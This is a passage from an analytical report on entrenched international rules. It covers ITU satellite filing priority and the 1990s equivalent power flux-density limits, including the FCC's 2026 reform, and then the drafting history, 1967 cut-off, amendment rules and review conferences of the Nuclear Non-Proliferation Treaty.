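- Since the late 1990s governments have had to provide *due diligence* information, such as the names of the manufacturer and the launch company and the dates in their contracts. The ITU also charges for processing.
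- The 90-day rule dates from 2012. Some operators had been moving one satellite briefly from position to position to keep several filings alive.
- Since 2015 the Bureau has had clearer instructions to investigate when reliable information suggests that a satellite is not really in use.

None of these remedies changes the order of the queue. They remove those who do not use their place, which addresses the complaint about speculation but not the developing countries' complaint that they arrived late.

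### Very large constellations

Satellites in low orbit move across the sky, so they have no fixed positions to reserve. Their operators need priority in using frequencies, which they also obtain by filing date. They must also respect separate power limits that protect geostationary satellites.

Paper satellites became a problem again in low orbit, because an operator could secure recognition for a constellation of thousands by launching one satellite. A 2019 conference therefore adopted launch deadlines for certain frequency bands. Under the rules in ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, once the seven-year period that begins at filing ends, an operator has two years to launch 10% of its constellation, five to launch 50% and seven to launch all of it. An operator that misses a deadline normally keeps rights in proportion to what it has launched. For example, if it has launched 20 of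 1,000 satellites by the first deadline, it can keep ten times that number, or 200.

Some operators have done little more than the minimum. The ITU's April 2025 list shows that Norway's STEAM-1 filing met the first milestone with 442 of 4,408 satellites. France's AST-NG-NC-QV filing, whose first deadline was still to come, had one satellite out of 5,538. Some operators have also asked for more time. The ITU rejected one request in July 2026, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026). In October the satellite company Open Cosmos asked for an extra year after missing its milestones.

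The filings have become much larger. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, including two constellations of 96,714 each. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, gives a higher total and estimates that 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made satellites are in orbit. China needs one working satellite in each of the two large constellations by the end of 2032 and about 9,700 in each by the end of 2034. Until then, anyone who files later for the same frequencies has to coordinate with these constellations, even though they may never be built.

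American plans are on a similar scale. *FCC Approves SpaceX's 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (Jewett, 2026) reports that SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in July 2026 for permission to launch 100,000 satellites for its next internet constellation, and that on 25 November the FCC approved a separate SpaceX system of one million satellites that would serve as data centres. Even with an FCC licence, a system's priority over other countries' satellites depends on the date of its ITU filing.

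China has informally complained at the United Nations that SpaceX's Starlink network is taking up frequencies and orbits. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* reports that some Chinese commentators think the December filing may have been meant to start a debate about the first-come rule. Others see it as a way to secure frequencies ahead of competitors. ITU study groups are now examining equitable access to certain satellite bands for the next conference, in Shanghai in 2027.

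## Satellite power limits set in the 1990s

Filing dates settle priority between low-orbit constellations, but usually not between a constellation and a geostationary satellite. In most of the bands they share, the constellation must protect the geostationary satellite from interference, even if the satellite arrives later. Numerical limits that governments adopted between 1997 and 2000 define how much protection the constellation must give.

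Low-orbit satellites can interfere with geostationary ones because a dish pointed at a geostationary satellite also picks up signals from any other satellite that crosses its line of sight. A satellite 600 km up is about 60 times closer than one in geostationary orbit, so the same transmission reaches the ground about 3,600 times stronger. A single satellite crosses the dish's view in seconds, but in a constellation of thousands another soon follows.

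### Equivalent power flux density

Power flux density is the radio power that arrives on each square metre. *Equivalent power flux density* (EPFD) adds up the power arriving from every satellite in a constellation and gives less weight to satellites in directions where the dish is less sensitive. ITU's *Limits on Equivalent Power-Flux Density (EPFD)* (2016) reproduces the formula from Article 22 of the Radio Regulations:

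epfd = 10 log₁₀ Σ [ 10^(Pᵢ/10) × Gₜ(θᵢ) / (4π dᵢ²) × Gᵣ(φᵢ) / Gᵣ,max ]

The sum Σ has one term for each satellite *i* that is visible from the dish.

- **10^(Pᵢ/10)** is the satellite's transmitter power in watts, within a standard slice of bandwidth. Pᵢ is the same power in decibels.
- **Gₜ(θᵢ)** is how strongly the satellite's antenna concentrates that power towards the dish. It depends on θᵢ, the angle between the centre of the satellite's beam and the dish.
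- **4π dᵢ²** is the area over which the power has spread by the time it has travelled the distance dᵢ, in metres.
- **Gᵣ(φᵢ) / Gᵣ,max** is the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction, as a fraction of its sensitivity straight ahead. φᵢ is the angle between the satellite and the line along which the dish points.
- **10 log₁₀** converts the total to decibels, a scale on which adding 3 doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten.

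The results are negative because the power is tiny, so −158 is stronger than −161.

Suppose the limit is −154 decibels relative to one watt per square metre. Each satellite transmits 0.01 watts from 1,000 km away, its antenna concentrates the signal 1,000-fold toward the dish, and the dish is 10,000 times less sensitive in the satellite's direction than straight ahead. One satellite then contributes 0.01 × 1,000 ÷ (4π × 10¹²) ÷ 10,000, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre, which is −161 decibels.

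| Satellites transmitting | EPFD | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −161 | 20% |
| 2 | −158 | 40% |
| 5 | −154 | 100% |
| 8 | −152 | 160% |
| 1, nearer the dish's line of sight | −151 | 200% |

In the last row, the satellite has moved to where the dish is only 1,000 times less sensitive, so it exceeds the limit by itself. Operators therefore stay within the limits by restricting how many satellites serve one place on the same frequencies, switching off satellites that come within a certain angle of the geostationary ring, and lowering transmission power. At first, SpaceX had to run Starlink with only one satellite serving each place on a given frequency.

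The limits vary with the frequency band, the size of the dish and the share of time the interference lasts. One set applies to each constellation and another to all constellations combined. Governments have still not agreed how constellations should share the combined limits.

### The conferences of 1997 and 2000

The 1997 conference adopted EPFD limits to help newcomers. According to the ITU, fixed limits let low-orbit systems use certain Ku- and Ka-band frequencies without negotiating with every geostationary system in the world. The 2000 conference adopted the current figures. Low-orbit systems had a vague duty to avoid "unacceptable interference", and the limits made it precise because an operator that met the limits had fulfilled that duty.

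Much of the calculation rested on guesses. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), the order that changed the American rules, traces the limits to "theoretical designs" for constellations that companies were then proposing. Few or no low-orbit systems operated under the limits for most of the following decades. The geostationary side of the calculation was also uncertain. SES, a Luxembourg operator that benefits from the limits, told the FCC that the Ka-band figures predate the first commercial geostationary satellite in that band. Viasat, an American operator that also benefits, says planners expected many small user dishes in the upper Ka band, where the limits are much stricter than in the lower.

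Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, called the power limits set in the 1990s a precautionary approach. The limits protected satellites that broadcast television and satellites that link fixed stations, including ones not yet built.

In 2019, governments took a different approach to bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz, where they were starting afresh. They expected geostationary satellites there to use *adaptive coding*, which slows a link down when the signal weakens instead of letting it fail. They set no equivalent power flux-density (EPFD) limits and instead capped the loss of service at 3% of a link's average throughput (the data it carries). The older limits stayed in the lower bands, where operators already relied on them. The 1988 orbital plan had followed the same pattern.

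### The 2023 compromise

Ten countries in the Americas, including the United States, proposed that the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-27) review the limits. The 2023 conference (WRC-23) refused to put this on the agenda. In its minutes, it instead invited technical studies "to ensure the continued protection" of geostationary networks, and asked for the results by 2027 "without any regulatory consequences". The earliest chance to change the limits is therefore the conference after WRC-27, in about 2031.

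The studies have gone slowly. In May 2025 the responsible ITU working party received nine contributions but had four sessions to discuss them, and it spent three of those introducing the documents. Its chair reported that members could not agree on a title for the combined text. The FCC blames delaying tactics, but it is not neutral, since the United States had asked for the review.

### What the operators argue

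SpaceX and Amazon told the FCC that looser rules would let up to eight satellites, instead of one, serve a place on the same frequencies, raising capacity there by 100% to 700%. Their best evidence is a set of tests that SpaceX ran in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana. In one test, eight satellites that stayed at least 4° from the geostationary ring cut the throughput of an ordinary geostationary link by less than about 0.7%. In Colombia, the share of time the link was down rose by about 0.05 percentage points.

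The satellite broadcaster DIRECTV and Viasat pointed out gaps in SpaceX's tests. SpaceX tested only the Ku band, did not cover a full year of rain, and placed its dishes at the centre of the geostationary beam, where reception is strongest. These are fair objections, but no opponent supplied measurements of its own. SES and the French operator Eutelsat could have, because both also run constellations outside geostationary orbit.

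An American study for the ITU compared the limits with the spacing of geostationary satellites. ITU rules presume that two of these satellites cause each other little interference if they are more than 6° apart in the Ku band or 8° in the Ka band. To be as well protected from each other as the EPFD limits protect them from constellations, they would have to be at least 25° apart in the Ku band and 46° in the Ka band. At those distances the geostationary ring would hold 14 satellites in the Ku band and seven in the Ka band. The comparison is imperfect, as Viasat noted, because interference from a constellation comes in bursts while interference from a fixed neighbour is constant.

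The economic estimates are weaker. A study by the economist Harold Furchtgott-Roth, which the Alliance for Satellite Broadband carries on its website, estimated the worldwide gain from replacing the limits at $10 billion to $100 billion. The FCC's staff agreed with its general conclusion but found that it assumed price cuts of 10% to 50% without justifying them. The staff's own estimate for the United States, $1.4 billion to $19.9 billion over five years, counts only operators' profits. Most of the range depends on whether market forecasts had already assumed looser rules. The research centre of the CCIA, a technology trade association, also commissioned an engineering study. *New Research Finds Outdated Satellite Interference Rules Are Constraining Broadband Growth* (Jones, 2026), written for the association, reports that the study found the limits hold back broadband without protecting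 existing services.

Geostationary operators reply that their satellites sit at fixed positions, so they cannot move to avoid interference. They also question the use of averages. Eutelsat calculated that a customer who loses 13.62% of throughput for 1% of the day has about 15 minutes of badly degraded service daily, even if the average loss stays under 3%. The FCC answered that this assumed an unusually small dish and two networks that both needed their full capacity at the same moment. Another simulation in the FCC's record modelled Amazon's system with sixteen satellites serving each location, as little as 2° from the geostationary ring. The share of time a link in Utah was down rose by 1.47 percentage points. This is strong evidence against those settings, but not against a rule that would forbid them.

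Their other argument concerns investment. SES said that operators had designed and launched Ku-band satellites expecting the limits to stay, and that removing them could strand those assets. According to the FCC, SES gave no economic evidence for this. SES was nevertheless willing to review the Ka-band limits, because it thinks the upper Ka-band figures overprotect geostationary satellites. Viasat submitted a report by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, which argued that the limits work like property rights and that abandoning them would impose interference costs and discourage investment.

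Companies' positions mostly depend on which satellites they operate. According to SatNews (2026), SpaceX said in March 2026 that the rules protect "outdated GSO [geostationary orbit] systems", while Viasat called SpaceX's proposals "bad science". However, Communications Daily's *Satellite Spectrum Sharing Changes Have Supporters and Detractors* (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge and a think tank's Open Technology Institute also considered the framework outdated. The Canadian operator Telesat agreed that the limits were ready for review but wanted a method that other countries could adopt.

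### The American decision of 30 April 2026

The FCC exempted SpaceX from the limits within the United States in January 2026, and Amazon in February. On 30 April it announced that all three commissioners had approved new rules for all operators (FCC, 2026). The rules cover satellite-to-ground transmissions at 10.7–12.7, 17.3–18.6 and 19.7–20.2 GHz.

Although the FCC speaks of replacing the limits, the text of the FCC order keeps them as one of two options. An operator can comply with EPFD as before. Otherwise it must reach an agreement with each geostationary network on the same frequencies, or show that it meets four conditions for any network with which it has no agreement:

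- It reduces the average throughput of a link that uses adaptive coding by no more than 3%.
- It increases the time a link is down by no more than 0.1 percentage points.
- For links without adaptive coding, such as television broadcasts, its interference stays at least 10.5 decibels below the receiver's own noise for 80% of the time.
- Its satellites stay silent within 3° of any geostationary satellite that serves the United States on the same frequencies.

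Operators must test their systems against 328 sample links drawn from ITU and FCC records. Under the second condition, a link that works 99.9% of the time could drop to 99.8%, which means nearly nine more hours of outage a year. A bank or hospital that pays for 99.99% would notice that much extra outage, but the FCC expects such customers to lose far less because their larger dishes pick up less interference from the side.

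The order offers no transition period, although some commenters had asked for up to 18 years. It also sets no limit on the combined interference from several constellations, because nobody had proposed a figure. This seems the weakest part of the new rules, since each constellation could pass the test separately. The FCC replied that constellations also have to avoid disturbing each other, which should reduce their combined effect, and that it could revisit the question later. When it published the order in May, the provisions creating the new test had no effective date because their paperwork requirements were still under review.

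### Outside the United States

The American rules do not breach the Radio Regulations, because Article 22, in the ITU text of 2003, allows the limits on transmissions to the ground to be "exceeded on the territory of any country whose administration has so agreed". The American decision therefore applies only on American territory. A satellite that has just served a customer in Montana must respect the old limits when its beam reaches Canada, and the FCC still requires this of the systems it licenses. The separate limits on transmissions from the ground and between satellites also remain. The ITU still checks filings against the limits, and it updated its *EPFD examination support* page for operators as recently as November 2026.

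Other governments can use the clause too. Colombia, Jordan and Nigeria submitted test results to the ITU jointly with SpaceX, which suggests some interest in looser rules but does not commit them to adopting any. Eutelsat, SES, Viasat and DIRECTV had urged the FCC to wait for the ITU, and some operators warned of a patchwork of national rules.

SatNews' *United States Finalizes 20 Agenda Item Positions Ahead of WRC-27 Spectrum Negotiations* (2026) reported on 23 November that the American positions for Shanghai were ready. EPFD has no agenda item of its own there, but delegates may put a review on the agenda of the following conference. In October, Kane and Scherer's *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (2026) urged Washington to support modern sharing rules and warned that China, the host, would push for regulations against American interests. Kane and Scherer work for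 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that had also argued in the FCC's proceeding for replacing the limits. The FCC hopes its test data and experience with the new rules will help persuade other countries.

### A right that its holders cannot sell

Brattle's comparison with property is partly right. Geostationary operators can rely on their protection, invest on that basis and keep it whether or not their equipment still needs it, but they cannot sell it. Even if Viasat accepted money from Amazon to tolerate more interference, Amazon would still have to show the ITU that it met the limits. Only a government can relax the limits, and only on its own territory.

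This prevents the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis expected for inefficient rules, in which those who would gain from a change compensate those who would lose. It also gives incumbents little reason to discuss new figures. The companies that asked the FCC for revised EPFD limits proposed no specific values, even though a number should be easy to bargain over.

The limits meet the test for entrenchment. They were based on constellations that existed only on paper, which have since given way to thousands of working satellites. Ten countries asked for a review, but the 2023 conference kept the subject off the agenda. Incumbents' investment is one barrier to changing the limits. The treaty also has no simplified procedure for updating the figures, so a change needs a place on a conference agenda and then broad agreement.

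The United States avoided these barriers by using an exception already in the treaty. Any state could do the same, but few have as large a market, and the FCC licenses both SpaceX and Amazon. The FCC's decision may weaken the pressure for reform, because two of the companies that most wanted reform now have relief at home. They still need access to other countries' markets, but they can ask each national regulator for the same exception. If enough regulators agree, the limits from 2000 could stay in the Radio Regulations while applying to less and less of the Earth's surface.

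## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: how the 1967 cut-off was written

A conference could in principle change a satellite power limit, but moving the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 would change which countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the date between them, and they seem to have spent much less effort on it than on whether West Germany could have a share in American weapons.

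### The private talks of 1966

Formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned ones. The United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs. By April 1966 the committee was stuck, mainly because the Soviet Union was determined to prevent NATO's proposed *multilateral force*, in which several allies, including West Germany, would jointly own and operate nuclear weapons. The two chairs therefore agreed to talk in private.

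Timerbaev (1999), a member of the Soviet team, describes these talks in detail in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, drawing on his memory and on archives. After informal soundings in Geneva in the summer of 1966, the foreign ministers, Andrei Gromyko and Dean Rusk, met in New York on 22 and 24 September and set up a working group. The group met at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel until shortly before Christmas, usually in the rooms of William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They negotiated in English to save time, and neither government was committed until it had approved the text.

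The group's first draft banned transfers of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries, whether directly or through a military alliance. President Lyndon Johnson rejected this wording at Camp David in early October because he would not risk a split in NATO. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, is credited with the solution, a ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". An alliance is a recipient, so these words ruled out the multilateral force without mentioning it. By December the group had agreed on Articles I and II, which contain the main duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states.

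*Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a study from the Moscow think tank PIR Center (2025), concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union alone decided the fate of both articles. But Washington also had to negotiate with its own allies, which took until the following spring. On 24 August 1967 the two governments separately submitted identical drafts to the Geneva committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Article III, on inspections, was still blank, but the definition of a nuclear-weapon State was complete. It remained unchanged through two more drafts and a UN General Assembly debate, and it appears in the final treaty.

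### Why the date lies in the past

The earlier drafts had used other tests, which Shaker (1980) sets out in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He had been a member of Egypt's delegation in Geneva.

| Draft | Which states count as nuclear powers | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| American, 17 August 1965 | Those with independent power to use nuclear weapons | Left blank |
| Soviet, 24 September 1965 | Parties "possessing nuclear weapons" | None |
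| American, 21 March 1966 | Those controlling nuclear weapons | Left blank |
| Identical drafts, 24 August 1967 | Those that have made and exploded a nuclear device | 1 January 1967 |

In July 1966 Britain pointed out that the Soviet version had no cut-off date, so a country could delay joining until it had built its own weapons. A country three years away from its first bomb in 1968, for example, could have stayed out, tested in 1971 and then joined with the same status as Britain. Every country close to a bomb would have had a reason to hurry and a reason not to sign. A future date would have had a similar effect by setting these governments a deadline. With a date already past, they could gain no legal status by waiting.

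Britain also objected that a country might "possess" weapons merely by having custody of them, so an ally that stored American bombs could have been classified as a nuclear power.

The Soviet foreign ministry told the party leadership that ten countries could soon begin producing nuclear weapons, among them Canada, Sweden, Czechoslovakia and West Germany, which worried Moscow most. US intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to produce them, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents.

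The drafters also chose to define a nuclear-weapon state by whether it had exploded a device. In April 1967 the analyst D. G. Brennan argued that a government's decision to make or acquire a bomb was a better criterion. An explosion is easier to detect and date than a decision, but in theory a country that had secretly tested before 1967 could have announced it later and claimed to be a nuclear-weapon state. One delegate complained that the definition in effect just named the five countries then known to have tested.

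According to Shaker, a sixth country to acquire nuclear weapons could, like India, join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon State unless the parties amended Article IX. He adds that the three governments that keep the treaty's official documents (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) might also refuse its accession. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, confirmed to American senators that the definition excluded any country that acquired the weapons after the cut-off date. In 1980, after India's 1974 test, Shaker still thought such a country was unlikely to seek membership.

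The two-class structure drew much criticism. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate, distinguished four groups of countries, from the superpowers to those with no prospect of a bomb, and doubted that one treaty could cover them all. Italian officials resented what they called "second-class status". A French embassy note quoted in Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* objected that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the others.

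These critics objected to the privilege itself. None of them was asking for a later date, which would only have enlarged the privileged group. Japan's representative at the United Nations said that the distinction would disappear only when every state had given up its nuclear weapons. Many members have always disliked the division between the two classes, but the evidence that they want a different cut-off is much weaker. This difference matters for whether the date is entrenched.

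American tactics in the General Assembly also explain why the definition survived. In April 1968 the State Department planned to isolate "near-nuclear" countries, such as India, from the large majority that had no prospect of building nuclear weapons. That majority gave up nothing by accepting the cut-off, which also held back their neighbours. The Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. India, France, Brazil and Argentina were among the 21 countries that abstained.

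### "Transfer" and "control"

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon States may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, directly or indirectly. They also may not help a non-nuclear-weapon State make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties may not receive such weapons or control over them, make them, or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", such as charges for digging canals, because no one could show a technical difference between these and bombs.

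The treaty bans assistance only to non-nuclear-weapon States. A nuclear-weapon State may therefore help another with weapon design, but may not give it a finished warhead. Meeting the cut-off therefore has practical value. Shaker points out that a country that tested after it could not qualify for design help under the US Atomic Energy Act. When he wrote, Britain was the only nuclear-weapon State that had received such help.

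The drafters put off defining a nuclear weapon. The American draft of March 1966 left the definition blank, and the United States said experts could fill it in later, but they never did. Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at Foster's agency, thought that a definition might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded to NATO. Rusk told the Senate in 1968 that the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. On this reading, a NATO ally could own the aircraft and missiles.

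The Americans told the Soviet negotiators that "control" meant the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. By this definition, an ally with suitable aircraft and trained pilots has no control as long as the American president can refuse permission. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet side did not oppose this definition, but said that control also included possession.

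### The understanding about NATO

The United States has shared nuclear weapons with its allies since 1954. Under the present arrangements, described in Hood's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026), American bombs are stationed in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States keeps custody of them in peacetime, but in a war it could authorise allied crews, who train for the task, to use them. Every NATO member except France also belongs to the Nuclear Planning Group, which develops the alliance's nuclear policy.

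The Soviet and American ministers discussed these arrangements in September 1966. Timerbaev says they agreed that the treaty would rule out giving weapons, or control over them, to a group of states, but would not affect existing arrangements within alliances, including joint planning. On 28 April 1967 the United States gave the Soviet delegation its interpretation in writing. Under that interpretation, the treaty did not cover consultation among allies or the stationing of weapons on their territory, because neither involved a transfer. A transfer would occur only after a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling."

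The American paper also said that a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France. The Soviet delegation replied on 27 May that it would not be bound by this unilateral reading. According to Timerbaev, the delegation did not otherwise object to the interpretation. Foster answered that he was not asking for Soviet agreement.

Both governments had reasons not to press the matter further. The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and it might want to station its own in Eastern Europe. The United States needed its allies to sign. In January 1967, Foster assured the West German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. American officials also wanted to avoid flaunting to the Soviets arrangements aimed at Soviet-bloc targets.

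The United States put its side of the understanding in writing, while the Soviet Union mostly stayed silent. In April 1968 Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told the US defence secretary that the Soviet Union had refused to endorse NATO's arrangements explicitly. But the Americans had warned it that a very serious problem would arise if it officially opposed their interpretation. Silence can bind a state in international law if the circumstances called for an objection, but Katzenbach did not expect the Soviet Union to be bound.

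### Whether sharing breaks the treaty

Many parties say that moving a bomb to another country's territory, or letting that country's pilots train with it, is a transfer. They also argue that a government that helps decide nuclear policy has some control over the weapons, and that a pilot who drops one in wartime clearly has control of it.

NATO governments reply that a transfer requires both the weapon and control over it to change hands, which does not happen in peacetime. They add that the treaty does not mention training or consultation. For wartime use, the United States argues that the treaty would no longer apply.

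Hood tested both positions against the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation. The wartime argument failed because nothing in the text suspends the treaty in a war. Article X implies the opposite, since it lets each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events justify withdrawal. She found no answer on stationing, training and joint planning. "Transfer" can mean moving something from one place to another, which would forbid stationing, or handing over possession or control, which would allow it.

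The drafting history does not settle these points either, because not all the other negotiators knew about the American interpretation. Shaker says the United States showed it to key delegations, but a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. Czechoslovakia's delegate praised Articles I and II for leaving no loopholes. The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. India's position helps NATO's case a little, because its delegate complained that the final text did nothing about stationing or training, so at least one critic read it as permitting both.

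Russia has used both arguments. On 27 April 2015 it accused the United States and its NATO allies of violating the treaty (Alberque, 2017). In 2023 it began stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus and training Belarusian forces, a possibility Moscow had kept open in 1967. President Vladimir Putin defended this by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades.

### Counting the vetoes in Article VIII

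Any party may propose an amendment, and the three governments that keep the treaty's documents must call a conference on it if a third of the parties ask for one. The proposal then needs the two majorities described earlier, one to approve it and one to ratify it. Each majority must include every nuclear-weapon State and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the three governments circulated the proposal.

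The No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum counted 191 parties in January 2021. With that number, the rule works out as follows.

| Step | Number of parties needed | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a conference | 64 | No one |
| Approving the amendment | 96 | Every nuclear-weapon State and Board member in the treaty |
| Bringing it into force | 96 ratifications | The same states |
| Applying it to everyone else | Up to 95 further ratifications | Each state, for itself |

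The vote needs a majority of all parties to the treaty, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. Diplomats from 130 states took part in the 2026 review conference. At a meeting of that size, the required 96 votes would be nearly three quarters of the states present.

The Board has 35 members, according to the IAEA (2025). All five nuclear-weapon States sit on it, so their separate right to block an amendment does not currently increase the number of states with a veto. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists India and Pakistan among the members for 2025–26. Neither has joined the NPT, so 33 states had a veto.

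In September 2026 the IAEA's members elected eleven countries to new terms on its Board of Governors, including Brazil, Nigeria and Sweden but not Pakistan, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (*国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国*, 2026). The Board itself chooses thirteen of its members, and India has regularly been one of these, so the number of vetoes is now probably 34.

Most of these countries do not have nuclear weapons. Togo, for example, can block only amendments proposed during its term on the Board, which ends in 2027. The number of possible vetoes has also risen without any change to the NPT. The Board has grown from 23 seats to 35 over the IAEA's history (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*), and each seat added since the treaty took effect allows one more country to hold a veto.

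The rule in the last row of the table came from Romania. Under the August 1967 draft, an amendment with enough ratifications would have bound every party. On 19 October 1967 Romania proposed that an amendment should bind only the states that ratified it. Other members of the Geneva committee agreed, and the two chairs put the change into their draft of January 1968. The rule protects states from new duties imposed by a majority. But it also means that an amendment to the cut-off could win the required majority, avoid a veto from any of the roughly 34 states that hold one, and still leave 95 parties under the old definition.

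Timerbaev says the two chairs saw a demanding amendment procedure as essential to the treaty's strength. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that analysts generally agree that amendment is virtually impossible and that the treaty would probably not survive an attempt. The prediction that it would not survive is harder to check, since the parties have never amended the text, but governments may act on it anyway. Anyone who opened the treaty to change the cut-off would also have to expect proposals on nuclear sharing, disarmament deadlines and inspections.

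### What the non-nuclear states won

The first American and Soviet drafts required little of the nuclear powers beyond not spreading their weapons. During 1967 and 1968 the other states obtained several additions, and Mexico and Sweden were especially active.

The most important is Article VI, on disarmament. The early drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, asked for a separate article in March 1966. On 19 September 1967 Mexico supplied a text that would have obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate, with all speed, a ban on the use of nuclear weapons and the destruction of all stocks. The two chairs kept the duty to negotiate but removed the list of measures. Sweden then had "at an early date" added to the clause on ending the arms race, and "nuclear" added before "disarmament". Romania wanted concrete measures within five years, but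 the Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March 1968.

Article VI requires all parties, including those without nuclear weapons, to "pursue negotiations in good faith", but it sets no deadline and does not require them to reach an agreement. The parties have argued about compliance ever since, and the loose wording makes a violation difficult to prove. Hood nevertheless thinks that opponents of nuclear sharing now have a better case under Article VI than under Articles I and II.

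Article VII confirms that groups of states may ban nuclear weapons from their regions by treaty. Mexico proposed this provision in July 1966, while it was helping to negotiate such a treaty for Latin America. The two chairs first put it in the preamble and did not give it its own article until January 1968.

Non-nuclear states also secured regular review conferences. The Soviet Union had worried that these would reopen the basic obligations. The August 1967 draft provided for only one, five years after the treaty took effect. Sweden proposed letting a majority of parties call another every five years, and Britain added that the conferences should also examine progress towards the aims in the preamble, which go beyond Article VI. Mexico and others strengthened Article IV, on access to peaceful nuclear technology.

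These gains concern what the nuclear-weapon States owe the others. None of them changes which states belong to the group or sets a date for its special status to end.

### The 1995 extension

The non-nuclear states did win a time limit of a kind. Both superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy suggested renewable terms that each country could leave with six months' notice, and Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, suggested renewal every five years. Switzerland argued that an indefinite commitment made little sense in such a fast-changing field. The compromise in Article X was a conference after 25 years. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, thought even 25 years was too long to give up the nuclear option.

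At that conference, a simple majority of the parties could choose between an indefinite extension and fixed periods. Neither the nuclear-weapon States nor the members of the IAEA Board had a veto, so the non-nuclear states could have outvoted all five nuclear-weapon States on this one question.

The parties met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the nuclear-weapon States reaffirmed that they would seek to eliminate their arsenals. In the extension decision, reproduced on the website America's Best History, the parties also called for a stronger review process. In a separate resolution, they supported a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

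A fixed extension would have preserved some leverage, because the nuclear-weapon States would have had a reason to show progress on disarmament as each expiry or renewal date approached. A single period would have ended on a known date, and a series of periods might have let the parties take stock before each renewal. After 1995 a dissatisfied party could refuse to agree to a review document or leave the treaty, but leaving usually hurts that party more than the nuclear-weapon States.

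The others gave up less than it might seem, though. Most of them wanted the treaty because it restrained their neighbours, so threatening to let it lapse would have threatened their own security too. Their leverage lay mainly in the embarrassment and uncertainty that a deadline would have caused, which would have put pressure on the nuclear-weapon States over Article VI rather than over the cut-off date.

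### The review conferences

Review conferences have met roughly every five years since 1975, and the parties try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed to do so in 1980, 1990 and 1995, according to Timerbaev, usually because of disputes over disarmament and nuclear testing. The three most recent conferences also failed, for reasons that Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes:

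- In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which the parties had endorsed twenty years earlier.
- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.
- In 2026 the main dispute was between the United States and Iran. The conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May. The final draft, eight pages long, stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection.

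The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty stayed in force, and delegates had repeatedly expressed general support for it. The failures show that the parties cannot agree on how well the treaty works. They are poor evidence about the cut-off date, which caused none of the three disputes.

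Even a successful review conference would not have changed the 1967 cut-off date. Under Article VIII, a review conference examines how the treaty is operating, while changing the text requires a separate amendment procedure. A final document that every party accepted could at most guide how parties interpret the existing text.

The parties have sometimes relied on interpretation to avoid amending the treaty. Article II does not expressly forbid non-nuclear-weapon States from helping other countries build nuclear weapons. In 1980 the Scandinavian countries, among others, wanted the conference to declare that these States had a duty not to help. Most delegations were reluctant to question the treaty's wording, and the proposal failed. Timerbaev writes that the parties gradually came to accept the duty as implied, because without it the treaty would defeat its own purpose. They could do so because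 nothing in Article II contradicts the duty, whereas the date in Article IX leaves no comparable gap for interpretation to fill.

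## The nuclear-armed states outside the 1967 cut-off

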